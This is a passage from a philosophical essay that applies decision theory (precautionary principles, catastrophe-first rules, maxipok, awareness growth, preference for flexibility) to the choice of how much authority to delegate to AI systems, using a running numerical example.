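Two hypothetical plans for delegating to AI illustrate the proof. People could lose control for a generation or permanently under either plan. Both outcomes are catastrophic, but permanent loss is worse.

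| | 60% chance | 30% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Goes well | Control lost for a generation | Control lost for good |
| Plan Y | Goes well | Control lost for good | Control lost for a generation |

Both plans have a 40% chance of catastrophe, so the precautionary condition makes both acceptable. But swapping Y's two catastrophes turns it into X and makes the worse one less likely, so under covariance only X is acceptable. A choice function assigns only one set of acceptable options to each menu, so the chooser has to give up one of the conditions.

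The natural response is to drop the claim that equal chances of catastrophe make two options equally acceptable, because no one who cares about avoiding disaster should be indifferent between X and Y. Stewart notes that supporters of precaution might reject the claim, and his first theorem doesn't apply to a principle without it.

That response doesn't help with the second theorem, which uses Peterson's weaker condition. Stewart applies this condition only to options with exactly one catastrophic outcome each and compares the total chance of that outcome, so the condition gives the right answer about the nuclear plant. He also replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one. It requires only one pair of options in which one option is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe. The two options must have the same possible outcomes, one of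 them catastrophic and none negligibly unlikely.

For example, suppose AI administration could be introduced slowly or quickly. Either way, the outcome could be worth 0, 50 or 100, and only 0 would be catastrophic.

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 50 | Chance of 100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 80% | 10% | 50 |
| Fast | 20% | 10% | 70% | 75 |

If ten extra percentage points count as "sufficiently more likely", the precautionary condition forbids the fast way, so anyone who thinks the fast way is permissible has to reject that condition.

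The proof takes only a few lines because one condition nearly denies the other. The theorem is therefore less surprising than Peterson's, but it shows that a supporter of precaution can never accept a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe in exchange for a benefit, however large. Peterson's example of drug trials suggests that most of us do accept some such exchanges. We keep testing new medicines on people, knowing that some trials will end in tragedy, because the benefits are large enough.

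### Why incomparable values don't help

Someone might still hope that the contradictions disappear when the options cannot be compared. Stewart shows how a choice function can represent such cases. The chooser has several rankings, one for each permissible way of weighing their values, and an option is acceptable if it comes first in at least one of them.

The running example has this structure because G and B rank the options in opposite orders. Broad delegation and refusing are both acceptable, and neither is better than the other. Limited delegation does not come first in either ranking, so it is unacceptable unless the chooser can also use expected value.

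Stewart's theorems cover choosers like this one because neither contradiction depends on whether the chooser can say which option is better. The first contradiction comes from calling plan Y both acceptable and unacceptable, and the second comes from calling the fast way of introducing AI administration both acceptable and unacceptable. Daniel Steel had objected to Peterson's Archimedean condition, arguing that nobody could say, without being arbitrary, which change in the chance of catastrophe would precisely offset a loss elsewhere. Stewart's condition doesn't require a precise offset.

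If uncertainty is so deep that you can't compare the chances of catastrophe under any two options, the precautionary conditions never apply, so they can't produce a contradiction, but they can't guide you either. Stewart also doubts that precaution has any interesting application unless someone can give at least a rough, provisional description of the outcomes.

The theorems don't affect rules about evidence or the burden of proof. They don't rule out maximin either, because maximin violates Peterson's conditions. The slow and fast ways of introducing AI administration have the same worst outcome, so maximin permits both, even though one is twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

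The theorems also assume that the chooser can say which outcomes are catastrophic. Stewart remarks that this requires strong assumptions about measuring value. Identifying catastrophic outcomes may be the hardest requirement to meet in a transformative choice, because people who hold G may not think that any of the three options could end in catastrophe.

### Avoiding catastrophe first

Both precaution and trade-offs seem reasonable, so one way out is to apply them in sequence. Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel propose minimising the chance of catastrophe first and using expected value only to break ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the rule with two utility functions. The first, $u_1$, is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, so that

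$$EU_1(A)=-P(\text{catastrophe}\mid A)$$

The second, $u_2$, measures ordinary costs and benefits. You choose the option with the highest $EU_1$, and if several tie, you choose the one among them with the highest $EU_2$.

In the running example, let the scores in the table serve as $u_2$ and suppose that any score below some line is catastrophic. At p = 0.6 the results are:

| Catastrophic scores | Chance of catastrophe: refusing | Limited | Broad | Choice |
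|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | Broad |
| Below 10 | 0% | 0% | 40% | Limited |
| Below 35 | 0% | 40% | 40% | Refusing |
| Below 45 | 100% | 40% | 40% | Broad |

With the line at 10, only broad delegation risks catastrophe. Refusing and limited delegation tie, and limited delegation wins on expected value, 54 to 40. With the line at 35, a score of 30 also counts as catastrophic, so only refusing is safe. With the line at 45, refusing is certain to be catastrophic. Limited and broad delegation tie, and broad delegation wins on expected value, 60 to 54. The rule therefore ends up recommending broad delegation, the riskiest option, when the line is raised to 45, even though a higher line is supposed to mean more caution.

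This rule accepts Peterson's weaker condition and gives up trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary benefits. It can handle plans X and Y because their chances of catastrophe are equal, so it can use $u_2$ to favour the milder disaster. But it keeps one of maximin's faults, since with the line at 10 it still picks limited over broad delegation when p is 0.99.

Ties are also rare in practice. The second step mattered here because refusing and limited delegation both had zero chance of catastrophe. If limited delegation had a 0.1% chance and refusing had none, the rule would recommend refusing, however large the benefits of delegating.

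Stefánsson's own objection is that if the line between catastrophic and other outcomes is sharp, a trivial difference can have enormous consequences. He imagines a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic. All the experts agree on the largest number of patients who might need intensive care, and the economic gain from staying open seems to justify that risk. A fringe expert then predicts one more patient, just enough to reach the number that the government counts as catastrophic. If there is any chance that this expert is right, no economic gain can justify staying open.

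Making the line vague leads to a different problem, because the rule can then rank options in a circle. Imagine 30 small steps from limited to broad delegation, each of which adds a point under G and takes one away under B. At p = 0.6, each step raises expected value by 0.2. If the line is vague, no single step seems to cross it, so the rule ranks each step above the one before. But limited delegation is clearly on the safe side of the line and broad delegation clearly isn't, so the rule also ranks the starting point above the end. If the rule permits either option when a step falls in the vague area, the circle is still possible, and if it permits neither, the chooser has no acceptable option.

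Probabilities raise a similar problem. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They were almost certainly wrong, but Stefánsson doubts that anyone could justifiably have been 100% sure of that. Without that certainty, the rule would have required physicists to abandon the experiment. The rule could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but that threshold would also have to be either sharp or vague.

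Stefánsson accepts that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may be different in kind from anything less bad. He also accepts Bartha and DesRoches's practical defence that the rule may work better than expected value when nobody can estimate the numbers well. Losing control to AI systems seems to come in degrees, so his objection about the line between catastrophes and lesser harms is strongest for harms of this kind.

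In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2019) proved further results about the difficulty of combining precaution with any trade-offs. One consequence is that the principle may allow each of several chemicals separately but forbid them all together, even if they don't interact. Similarly, a hospital network manager who applied the principle separately to proposals to delegate booking, then budgets, then hiring might approve a combination that the principle forbids.

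### Weighing first, then caution

Stewart's repair reverses the order. The chooser first keeps only the E-admissible options, those that are best under at least one combination of the chooser's probabilities and utility functions. The chooser then uses gamma-maximin to pick the remaining option with the highest minimum expected value.

When p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, refusing is not E-admissible, and gamma-maximin selects limited delegation over broad delegation. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.2 makes all three options E-admissible, and gamma-maximin then selects refusing.

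The two repairs disagree most when the chooser knows p exactly. The table puts the line of catastrophe at 10.

| What the chooser knows about p | Catastrophe first | Stewart's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.6 | Limited | Broad |
| From 0.3 to 0.7 | Limited | Limited |
| From 0.2 to 0.7 | Refusing or limited, undecided | Refusing |

With a single probability, Stewart's rule is the same as expected value, so at p = 0.6 it allows a 40% chance of the worst outcome. Its caution comes only from the chooser's lack of information, whereas the catastrophe-first rule is cautious because the outcome is bad, and remains so even with better evidence about p. In the last row, the catastrophe-first rule still excludes broad delegation, but it can't select one of the remaining options because limited delegation may be worth more or less than 40. Stewart's rule doesn't need a threshold for catastrophe,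 but its result depends on the exact lower bound of p.

Stewart argues that his order should appeal to people who favour expected value, because every option must pass some assessment of its costs and benefits before caution applies. Committed supporters of precaution may prefer the other order. He also mentions people who reject both orders because they think a very large gain in safety is worth some loss of expected value, and a very large gain in expected value is worth some loss of safety. He doesn't know of a precise and coherent version of that view.

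In the running example, Stewart's rule agrees with gamma-maximin on its own. In Troffaes's coin example they differ. Gamma-maximin picks the option that guarantees 2.35, which is never best when all three options are available. Stewart's rule removes that option and picks the second option, whose expected value might be as low as 2.28. This is an improvement, but the result now depends on an option that nobody chooses, as can also happen with minimax regret. If the first option is removed, the guaranteed 2.35 becomes best under some probabilities, so it survives the rule's first step and wins the second step. This violates the principle that acceptable options stay acceptable when others are removed, which Stewart describes as a central test of coherence.

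### Who may draw the line?

A catastrophe-first rule gives a great deal of power to whoever defines catastrophe. In the running example, that person can justify limited delegation by setting the threshold at 10, or refusal by setting it at 35, without saying how likely people are to hold G.

Peterson himself proposed a rule with a similar cutoff in 2003. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it removes any option with some chance of an outcome below a fixed level, and a different rule is used to choose among the rest. With the level at 45, it would remove all three options. Steel suggests choosing a safety target and counting any failure to meet it as the harm to avoid. This makes the cutoff easier to discuss in public, but someone still has to choose the target.

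The people who decide what counts as a catastrophe may leave out harms that others consider catastrophic. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) discuss rules that excluded men who have sex with men from donating blood because HIV was more common among them. They extend the catastrophe-first model to include *ethical* catastrophes, so that it covers discrimination as well as infection. Losing self-government could also count as an ethical catastrophe, even if everyone's health improved.

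The Wingspread statement requires an open and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected. This is a reasonable requirement for a hospital network, which can ask its staff and patients. The requirement would also stop an AI company from defining catastrophe so narrowly that its own product could never cause one. But an open process can consult only people who are alive now, with their current values. If they define catastrophe by those values, people who later hold G may think that definition deprived them of something good for no reason. To define it by later values, they would have to know what those values will be.

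### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

Some philosophers who care about the very long term use a rule based only on catastrophe. Under Nick Bostrom's *maxipok* principle, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Stefánsson notes that the catastrophe-first rule implies maxipok if extinction is the catastrophe.

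MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Against Maxipok* that following the Maxipok principle could make the future worse. They imagine that terrorists might use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok recommends the world government anyway.

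The full paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), gives a formula for such cases. Let $P_b$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if you do nothing and $K_b$ the value of the future if you avoid it. Let $P_x$ and $K_x$ be the same quantities if you take action x. The action changes expected value by

$$(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. If a future without catastrophe is worth 100, the world government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 and loses 1 × 5 = 5. It is therefore worse by 4 points overall, but only the gain counts under maxipok.

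Broad delegation could produce the same result. Suppose only extinction counts as catastrophic, and AI systems with wide authority would stop a pandemic that would otherwise have a 1% chance of killing everyone. A catastrophe-first rule would then favour broad delegation even if people were almost certain to hate living under it.

MacAskill and Assadi think maxipok depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, that nearly all possible futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, whatever we do. If so, the chance of ending up in the good group is all that matters. They object that a surviving civilisation need not become a good one. An immortal dictator, for instance, might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Different groups might also divide the future's resources, some using them well and others badly, which would produce results in between. The running example also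 includes intermediate results, since limited delegation scores 70 or 30.

They also point out that handing control to AI could lock in values and institutions for a very long time without being an existential catastrophe. Their suggestions include postponing irreversible decisions and requiring governments to reauthorise major international laws. A similar rule for delegating to AI would return authority to people unless they voted to renew the delegation.

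One commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb at best, so examples where it fails don't refute it, and it should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other simple rule. The commenter also suspected that most ways of locking in a worse future would destroy over 90% of its value, and would therefore already count as existential catastrophes. Another commenter observed that rival countries would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to preserve.

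The last point is an advantage of catastrophe-first rules, but it depends on drawing the line at something everyone fears, such as extinction. People who hold G and people who hold B can agree on that line, but it doesn't help them decide how much authority to give AI systems when extinction is not at stake. MacAskill and Assadi's alternative can address that question, but only if people can agree on how much worse a future is. Citizens who had grown up under the world government might not agree that their future had lost 5% of its value.

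## What if some outcomes cannot be foreseen at all?

Every rule discussed so far works from a list of possibilities, such as valuations G and B in the running example. But people who have lived for decades under broad delegation might come to care about something nobody can describe today, and then neither column of the table would represent their valuation. A chooser who suspects this can add an entry for whatever is missing, but it is hard to say anything useful about what goes in it.

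### Expecting to become aware of more

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that transformative choices in general are best understood as having some outcomes the chooser cannot foresee. In their view, a prospective parent doesn't know what the possible experiences are, let alone which one they will have, but expects to find out. Steele and Stefánsson call this *awareness growth*, meaning that the chooser comes to recognize more ways the world might be.

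A new parent might discover a new degree of something they had already considered, such as a level of tiredness at which they can still function reasonably well. They might also discover a factor they had never considered, for instance that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy the child's company.

Steele and Stefánsson argue by elimination that Paul's cases are special because the chooser can't list the possible outcomes. Not knowing which of several known outcomes will happen is an everyday problem, and they think being unable to give exact probabilities isn't unusual enough either. This argument will only persuade people who already agree with Paul that there is something special to explain, and Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa don't. Steele and Stefánsson also accept that any novel course of action can involve limited awareness, whether or not the novelty lies in how it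 feels, which makes their account easier than Paul's to apply to a government.

They disagree with Paul about what follows. The chooser can add a *residual state* to the list, a catch-all for possibilities they can't specify, and estimate how good each option would be in it. They should do this by asking how someone exactly like them, but aware of more, would judge the outcome. If $v$ is your present value function and $v^+$ is one you might have after your awareness grows, then

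$$v(A,E\mid v^+)=v^+(A,E)$$

That is, on the supposition that you would value option A in event E at 20 if you knew more, you should value it at 20 now. If you are unsure what you would think, you take an average:

$$v(A,E)=\sum_i P(v_i^+)\,v_i^+(A,E)$$

The average is correct only if you are sure that your awareness will grow and that nothing else about you will change, you expect the probabilities of the events to stay the same, and you don't care which of the value functions you end up with.

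Suppose p is 0.6, so that broad delegation is worth 60 on the listed valuations, and there is a 20% chance that something unlisted happens. You think a more aware version of you would then be equally likely to score broad delegation at 20 or −60, so it is worth −20 on average in the residual state. Overall it is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−20) = 44. If refusing is worth 40 whatever happens, broad delegation is still better, and would be worse only if its average value in the residual state were below −40.

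This resembles Pettigrew's fine-graining, but Pettigrew averages over every utility function you might come to have, whereas Steele and Stefánsson would have you defer only to future selves who are more enlightened. This difference can change which option is best. Suppose your credence of 0.6 in G combines a 0.3 chance that you come to hold G because you discover benefits you had not imagined and a 0.3 chance that you come to hold it because years of AI advice have weakened your interest in politics. There is a 0.4 chance that you discover what losing control is like and come to hold B. If you exclude the future self whose interest in politics has weakened, your credence in G is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and limited delegation is best instead of broad delegation.

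Steele and Stefánsson say you can surely have at least a little confidence that your awareness will grow in an enlightening way. But they don't provide a test for telling an enlightened self from a worn-down one, and people may disagree about this for the same reasons they disagree about delegation. They also say their principle may rarely apply, since you have to be able to imagine the future values.

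A cruder method is to give everything unforeseeable a single value. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the chooser picks a number $v^*$ for how good it would be to learn something that overturns their present view of the world, and gives each action a weight ξ for how likely it is to lead there. An action is then worth

$$\xi v^*+(1-\xi)\,EV$$

where EV is its expected value on the possibilities already considered. Broad delegation presumably has a higher ξ than refusing. That counts against it only if $v^*$ is below 60, its value on the listed valuations, and the formula doesn't tell us what $v^*$ should be. Steele and Stefánsson would use a generic attitude to the unknown only as a last resort, because past decisions can tell us something about how surprises turn out.

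### Precaution as a rule of thumb

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin use past surprises to defend the precautionary principle. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2013), they first show that in standard models nobody can believe that there are possibilities they have never thought of. In these models, believing something means that it is true in every possibility you consider, and those possibilities can't include the ones you have missed.

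Everyone has encountered events they had not considered, and nobody has ever been able to establish that they had considered everything. We also see other people overlook things that we know about, and we have no reason to think we are different. Grant and Quiggin conclude that induction from these experiences supports the claim that we are missing something, much as it supports the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow. They don't think this applies equally to every decision. If a problem is simple enough, and we noticed everything relevant in time in similar cases, we can reasonably treat our list of possible outcomes as complete.

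The argument for precaution applies when one option is well understood and the other depends on unknown possibilities. If most surprises are unpleasant, analysing only the known risks will make the poorly understood option look better than it is. A rule that favours the well-understood option corrects for this. Grant and Quiggin's *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2013) therefore presents precaution as a rule of thumb for people with limited awareness, not as the theory of ideal choice that the incoherence proofs targeted.

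They judge a rule of thumb by how well it would do in the eyes of someone who knew every possibility. The chooser can't make that calculation, but can look at how the rule has worked in similar situations. Grant and Quiggin state two versions:

- The *strong form* excludes any strategy that is open to unfavourable surprises, provided that a secure option exists.
- The *modified form* allows such a strategy if it includes a fallback option that limits the damage.

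Both need a secure option. Grant and Quiggin concede that without one, the principle might forbid everything, as critics such as Sunstein have said.

The strong form can be too cautious even when there is a secure option. Suppose a regulator is considering a project that seems worth 30 more than the status quo, and a study costing 5 would reveal any hidden hazard. The strong form forbids the study as well as the project, because if the study found a hazard, the regulator would reject the project and end up 5 worse off than if they had done nothing. Under the modified form, the regulator can pay for the study, gaining 25 if there is no hazard and losing 5 if there is. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified form does better than the strong form if an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. With these numbers, the study is worthwhile unless the chance of a hazard is above 5/6.

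Limited delegation looks like a strategy with a fallback because staff at the hospital network can overturn the AI system's decisions and go back to the old arrangements, whereas under broad delegation the managers have retired and nobody can replace them. At p = 0.6, limited delegation is worth 14 points more than refusing. By Grant and Quiggin's definition, it therefore counts as a fallback version of broad delegation only if abandoning it after a bad surprise would leave people less than 14 points worse off than if they had refused from the start.

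The rule also affects who looks for hazards. Grant and Quiggin consider a company that profits from a project while the rest of society bears any damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the company has no reason to pay for a study, which could only give the regulator grounds to say no. If the regulator rejects anything that might bring unfavourable surprises, the company has no chance of approval unless it pays for a study. This is a reason for putting the burden of proof on the company selling an AI system, even if the regulator has no idea what might go wrong.

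### Are surprises about your own values mostly bad?

Grant and Quiggin's defence depends on the claim that most surprises are unpleasant. This is plausible for interference with ecosystems, the case they mainly had in mind, but they don't think it holds everywhere. Pure research is done for the sake of its unforeseen results, so for research funding they suggest the opposite rule, which is to prefer an open-ended project to a predictable one unless the open-ended project's apparent cost exceeds a fixed budget.

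Steele and Stefánsson think we should ask how surprises have turned out in decisions of the same type. In career changes, for example, surprises may sometimes be moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. But it isn't obvious which type broad delegation belongs to. Like environmental engineering, it is large and hard to reverse, and like parenthood, it changes what people care about.

Even a good record of past surprises might mislead us. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that the possibilities we discover are not a random sample of those we had missed. People who like to act may tend to notice reasons in favour of their plans, and people who fear risk may notice reasons against. What we notice also depends on what we happen to read and whom we talk to. DiGiovanni doesn't think we can assume these biases cancel out, because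 we don't know which way they point on balance. If so, after discovering three unpleasant possibilities in a row, we still know little about whether the fourth will be unpleasant. From this, DiGiovanni argues that we can't compare the total consequences of our actions for everyone. *Cluelessness*, a later summary, restricts the argument to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. A hospital network planning for the next ten years can therefore largely ignore it, though a society choosing for many generations probably can't.

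Surprises about values have a further problem. The person judging the surprise has changed, so a count of good and bad surprises depends on when you ask. Suppose 70 out of 100 people come to hold some value they had never imagined, and are glad. Afterwards they would report 70 good surprises, but they might have called the same change bad if you had described it to them beforehand. Paul gives a similar example of a woman who would not have wanted a child but is pleased to have one.

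It seems reasonable to expect ordinary unpleasant surprises from broad delegation, such as failures that nobody knows how to repair. The evidence that unforeseen changes in values are mostly bad is much weaker. A cautious chooser could instead argue that broad delegation is hard to reverse. People who refuse can still delegate if they later discover an unexpected benefit, but people who delegate may be stuck if they discover an unexpected harm.

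### Degrees of membership

The chooser could state how much worse surprises might be and see what follows, instead of just assuming that they are bad. Dominitz and Manski (2026) offer a way to do this in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They want a theory that people can use in practice.

Dominitz and Manski think standard decision theory is too rigid in treating every state as either possible or not. Manski and others compared climate policies by assuming that one of six well-known climate models was correct, but there was no good reason to think any of them was. Cogley and Sargent treated the US central bank as averaging over three models of the economy from 1960 onwards, although economists had not yet developed two of them. They gave each of those two a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been more accurate to place both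 in a residual state.

They give each state *s* a *degree of membership*, μ(s), between 0 and 1, which measures how far it belongs on the list of possibilities. The term comes from fuzzy set theory. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1, so you can raise one without lowering the others. The residual state, r, can also have a positive degree of membership.

Dominitz and Manski adapt two familiar rules. One picks the option with the highest weighted total,

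$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,u_s(A)$$

and the other is minimax regret with each regret multiplied by its weight:

$$\min_A\max_s\;\mu(s)\,R_s(A)$$

If G has a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, the weighted totals are 40 for refusing and 60 for broad delegation, so broad delegation leads by 20. This comparison leaves out limited delegation for now.

Nobody knows what the scores would be in the residual state, because otherwise that state would be an ordinary entry on the list. Dominitz and Manski propose putting bounds on the difference between the options. Suppose you think refusing will turn out 50 to 80 points better than broad delegation if something unlisted happens. With a residual weight of 0.2, this takes 10 to 16 points off broad delegation's lead of 20, so broad delegation stays ahead.

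| Residual weight | Points in favour of refusing | Better weighted total | Largest weighted regret: broad delegation | Largest weighted regret: refusing | Smaller regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 to 16 | Broad | 16 | 36 | Broad |
| 0.3 | 15 to 24 | No verdict | 24 | 36 | Broad |
| 0.42 | 21 to 33.6 | Refusing | 33.6 | 36 | Broad |
| 0.5 | 25 to 40 | Refusing | 40 | 36 | Refusing |

Under the weighted total, broad delegation is better when the residual weight μ(r) is below 0.25, and refusing is better when it is above 0.4. Between those values, the bounds are too wide to show which is better, so the chooser needs another rule. Weighted minimax regret always gives an answer here because it uses only the upper bound. Refusing has a weighted regret of 0.6 × 60 = 36 under G, and broad delegation has a weighted regret of 80μ(r) in the residual state. These are equal when μ(r) is 0.45,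 and above that the rule selects refusing.

If we put limited delegation back among the options, its weighted total is 54, only 6 behind broad delegation. If it would be as good as refusing in the residual state, because people could still back out, it beats broad delegation once the residual weight is above 0.12, and it beats refusing whatever that weight is. Under weighted minimax regret, it overtakes broad delegation at a residual weight of 0.225. A small allowance for the unforeseen is therefore enough to move the chooser from broad to limited delegation, though it would take a large one to move them from broad delegation to refusing.

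Dominitz and Manski illustrate such a bound with Grant and Quiggin's version of the precautionary principle. If the residual state can't favour the risky option but may strongly favour the safe one, precaution follows when the residual weight is high enough. Suppose instead that the unforeseen could favour either side by up to 80 points. The weighted total then favours broad delegation when the residual weight is below 0.25 and gives no verdict above that, so it never favours refusing. Weighted minimax regret favours broad delegation below 0.45, and the options tie from there on. The case for refusing thus depends on surprises being one-sided, which is hard to show for surprises about values.

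It is also hard to say what a residual weight of 0.3 means. With a finite list, dividing all the weights by their sum turns the weighted total into ordinary expected value, so a residual weight of 0.3 alongside 0.6 and 0.4 is equivalent to a probability of about 0.23. The new concept makes a real difference only to minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski admit that a chooser may find the residual state hard to weight, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers can use such weights.

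### Why weighted maximin goes wrong

Dominitz and Manski tried the same approach with maximin, multiplying each score by its state's weight and choosing the option whose lowest weighted score is highest. They don't recommend it, because it can violate two conditions they think any reasonable rule should meet. The first is that outcomes in a state with zero weight should not affect the choice. The second is that if a rule picks the option that is best in some state, giving that state more weight should not change the choice.

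The running example violates both. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the lowest weighted scores are 16 for refusing, 12 for limited delegation and 0 for broad delegation, so the rule selects refusing. If we add a valuation considered impossible and give it a weight of 0, every option's weighted score under it is 0. That becomes the lowest score for each option, so the rule ranks all three equally.

Next, we remove that valuation and raise the weight of B from 0.4 to 0.9. The lowest weighted score is now 24 for refusing (under G) and 27 for limited delegation (under B), so the rule switches to limited delegation. It does so even though refusing is the best option under B, and raising B's weight ought to strengthen the case for refusing.

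This happens because multiplying a positive score by a larger weight raises it, so giving B more weight makes it look less bad. Dominitz and Manski describe the reversal using negative scores, but it requires positive ones, since extra weight on a negative score makes it worse, as it should. The choice also depends on where the scale starts. If you subtract 100 from every score, the differences between the options stay the same, but with the original weights the rule picks limited delegation instead of refusing. The weighted total and weighted minimax regret don't have this fault, because they depend only on differences between options.

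### Uncertain future tastes

Economists have studied people who don't know what they will want later by looking at which options they keep open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu of options and later picks one item from it. This person may strictly prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one of them. Kreps proved that people whose choices follow certain patterns of this kind behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

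Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theory so that someone's ranking of menus reveals which future tastes they allow for. In the simplest version, a menu M is worth

$$W(M)=\sum_i \pi(u_i)\,\max_{A\in M}u_i(A)$$

where π is the probability of coming to have the utility function $u_i$. You assume that you will pick the best item by whatever tastes you turn out to have, and then average.

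In the running example, suppose you could wait until you knew your valuation and then choose between refusing and broad delegation. At p = 0.6, you would have a 60% chance of holding G and choosing broad delegation, worth 100, and a 40% chance of holding B and refusing, worth 40. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, compared with 60 for committing to broad delegation and 40 for committing to refusal. Adding limited delegation as an option doesn't change the value of waiting, because it isn't the best option under either valuation.

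Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, consider someone who knows that their picture of the future leaves out details. They argue that such a person may be unable to settle on one probability for each future taste, and should be allowed a set of them. The person then values a menu by the lowest result in the set Π:

$$W(M)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_i \pi(u_i)\,\max_{A\in M}u_i(A)$$

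This is gamma-maximin applied to menus. With p between 0.2 and 0.7, gamma-maximin recommended refusing, which is worth 40. A menu that includes both refusing and broad delegation is worth at least 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52. So a pessimist who can postpone the decision has no reason to rule out broad delegation permanently.

In another model by Epstein and colleagues, the chooser expects that some details may still be missing when the time comes to choose. They would then know only that their valuation is one of several, and would pick the option with the best worst case among those. Suppose there is an even chance that waiting will reveal nothing about whether you hold G or B. If it reveals nothing, you would refuse and get 40. At p = 0.6, keeping the choice open is worth 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 40 = 58, slightly less than committing to broad delegation at the start.

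These models seem to require a full list of future tastes, which a chooser facing the unforeseen doesn't have. But Kreps later suggested that the formula might merely describe the behaviour of someone who keeps options open without being able to foresee the possibilities. According to Epstein and colleagues, Kreps thought that choices between menus could not distinguish such a person from someone who had a list. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that anyone who never minds having extra options can also be described as extremely pessimistic about their future tastes. So a government's wish to keep its options open doesn't show whether it is averaging over possible valuations or preparing for the worst.

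Someone who overlooks a possible taste altogether will undervalue flexibility. If you consider only G, broad delegation is worth 100 whether or not you can get out of it, so you see no value in a way out. Ahn and Sarver (2013) work out when people's choices of menus, together with what they later pick from them, show that they had overlooked a taste they turned out to have.

Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who prefer fewer options because they expect to be tempted. Someone who holds B now and expects to be won over to G might likewise want to limit their later choice about delegation. Judged by B throughout, leaving the choice open has a 60% chance of ending in broad delegation, worth 0, and a 40% chance of ending in refusal, worth 40. Its expected value is 16, so this person would rather rule out broad delegation now and get 40 for certain. Parfit's young socialist has a similar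 reason not to leave matters to the rich man he may become.

The figure of 76 also assumes that your valuation becomes clear before you commit yourself. In these models, tastes arrive by themselves, whichever menu you choose. With a transformative choice, you may have to live with delegation to find out what you think of it, so keeping the choice open would mean trying delegation and leaving if you come to hold B. Let q be the chance that people who hold B would actually leave, and suppose that leaving returns them to 40. The trial is then worth

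$$0.6\times100+0.4\times40q=60+16q$$

The trial is worth 76 if they would certainly leave. It is worth 60, the same as committing to broad delegation from the beginning, if they would never leave because they have lost the skill or confidence to run things themselves. Being able to leave also adds nothing if living under delegation leads everyone to hold G, because nobody would then want to leave and the trial would be worth 100 with or without an exit.

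## By whose values is the worst case judged?

A trial of delegation looks perfect if living under delegation leads everyone to approve of it. This result assumes that we can compare a score under valuation G with one under valuation B, and that later approval makes an outcome good even if the choice itself produced the approval. Both assumptions affect which outcome counts as the worst.

### Changing the scale of one column

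A utility function represents which outcomes a person prefers and which gambles they would accept. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Adding a fixed number to every score under G, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes none of the choices that a person who holds G would make.

| Option | G as before | G lowered by 80 | G multiplied by 0.4 | B |
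|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 40 | −40 | 16 | 40 |
| Limited delegation | 70 | −10 | 28 | 30 |
| Broad delegation | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Lowering the G scores by 80 doesn't change how the options rank by expected value, because at a given p it lowers every option's expected value by the same amount. It doesn't change regret either, since regret is the gap between two scores in the same column. But the worst outcomes are now −40 for refusing, −10 for limited delegation and 0 for broad delegation, so the maximin choice changes from refusing to broad delegation.

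Multiplying the original G scores by 0.4 does change the expected values. At p = 0.6, the expected values are now 25.6 for refusing, 28.8 for limited delegation and 24 for broad delegation, so the best option changes from broad to limited delegation.

| Rule | G as before | G lowered by 80 | G multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, p = 0.6 | Broad | Broad | Limited |
| Minimax regret | Limited | Limited | Limited |
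| Inertia rule from refusal, p from 0.3 to 0.7 | Limited | Limited | Refusing |
| Maximin | Refusing | Broad | Limited |
| Gamma-maximin, p from 0.3 to 0.7 | Limited | Broad | Limited |
| Catastrophe first, line at 10, p = 0.6 | Limited | Broad | Limited |

Minimax regret gives the same answer in all three columns only because 0.4 is a fairly mild change. It recommends refusing if you multiply the G scores by less than 1/6, and broad delegation if you multiply them by more than 4/3.

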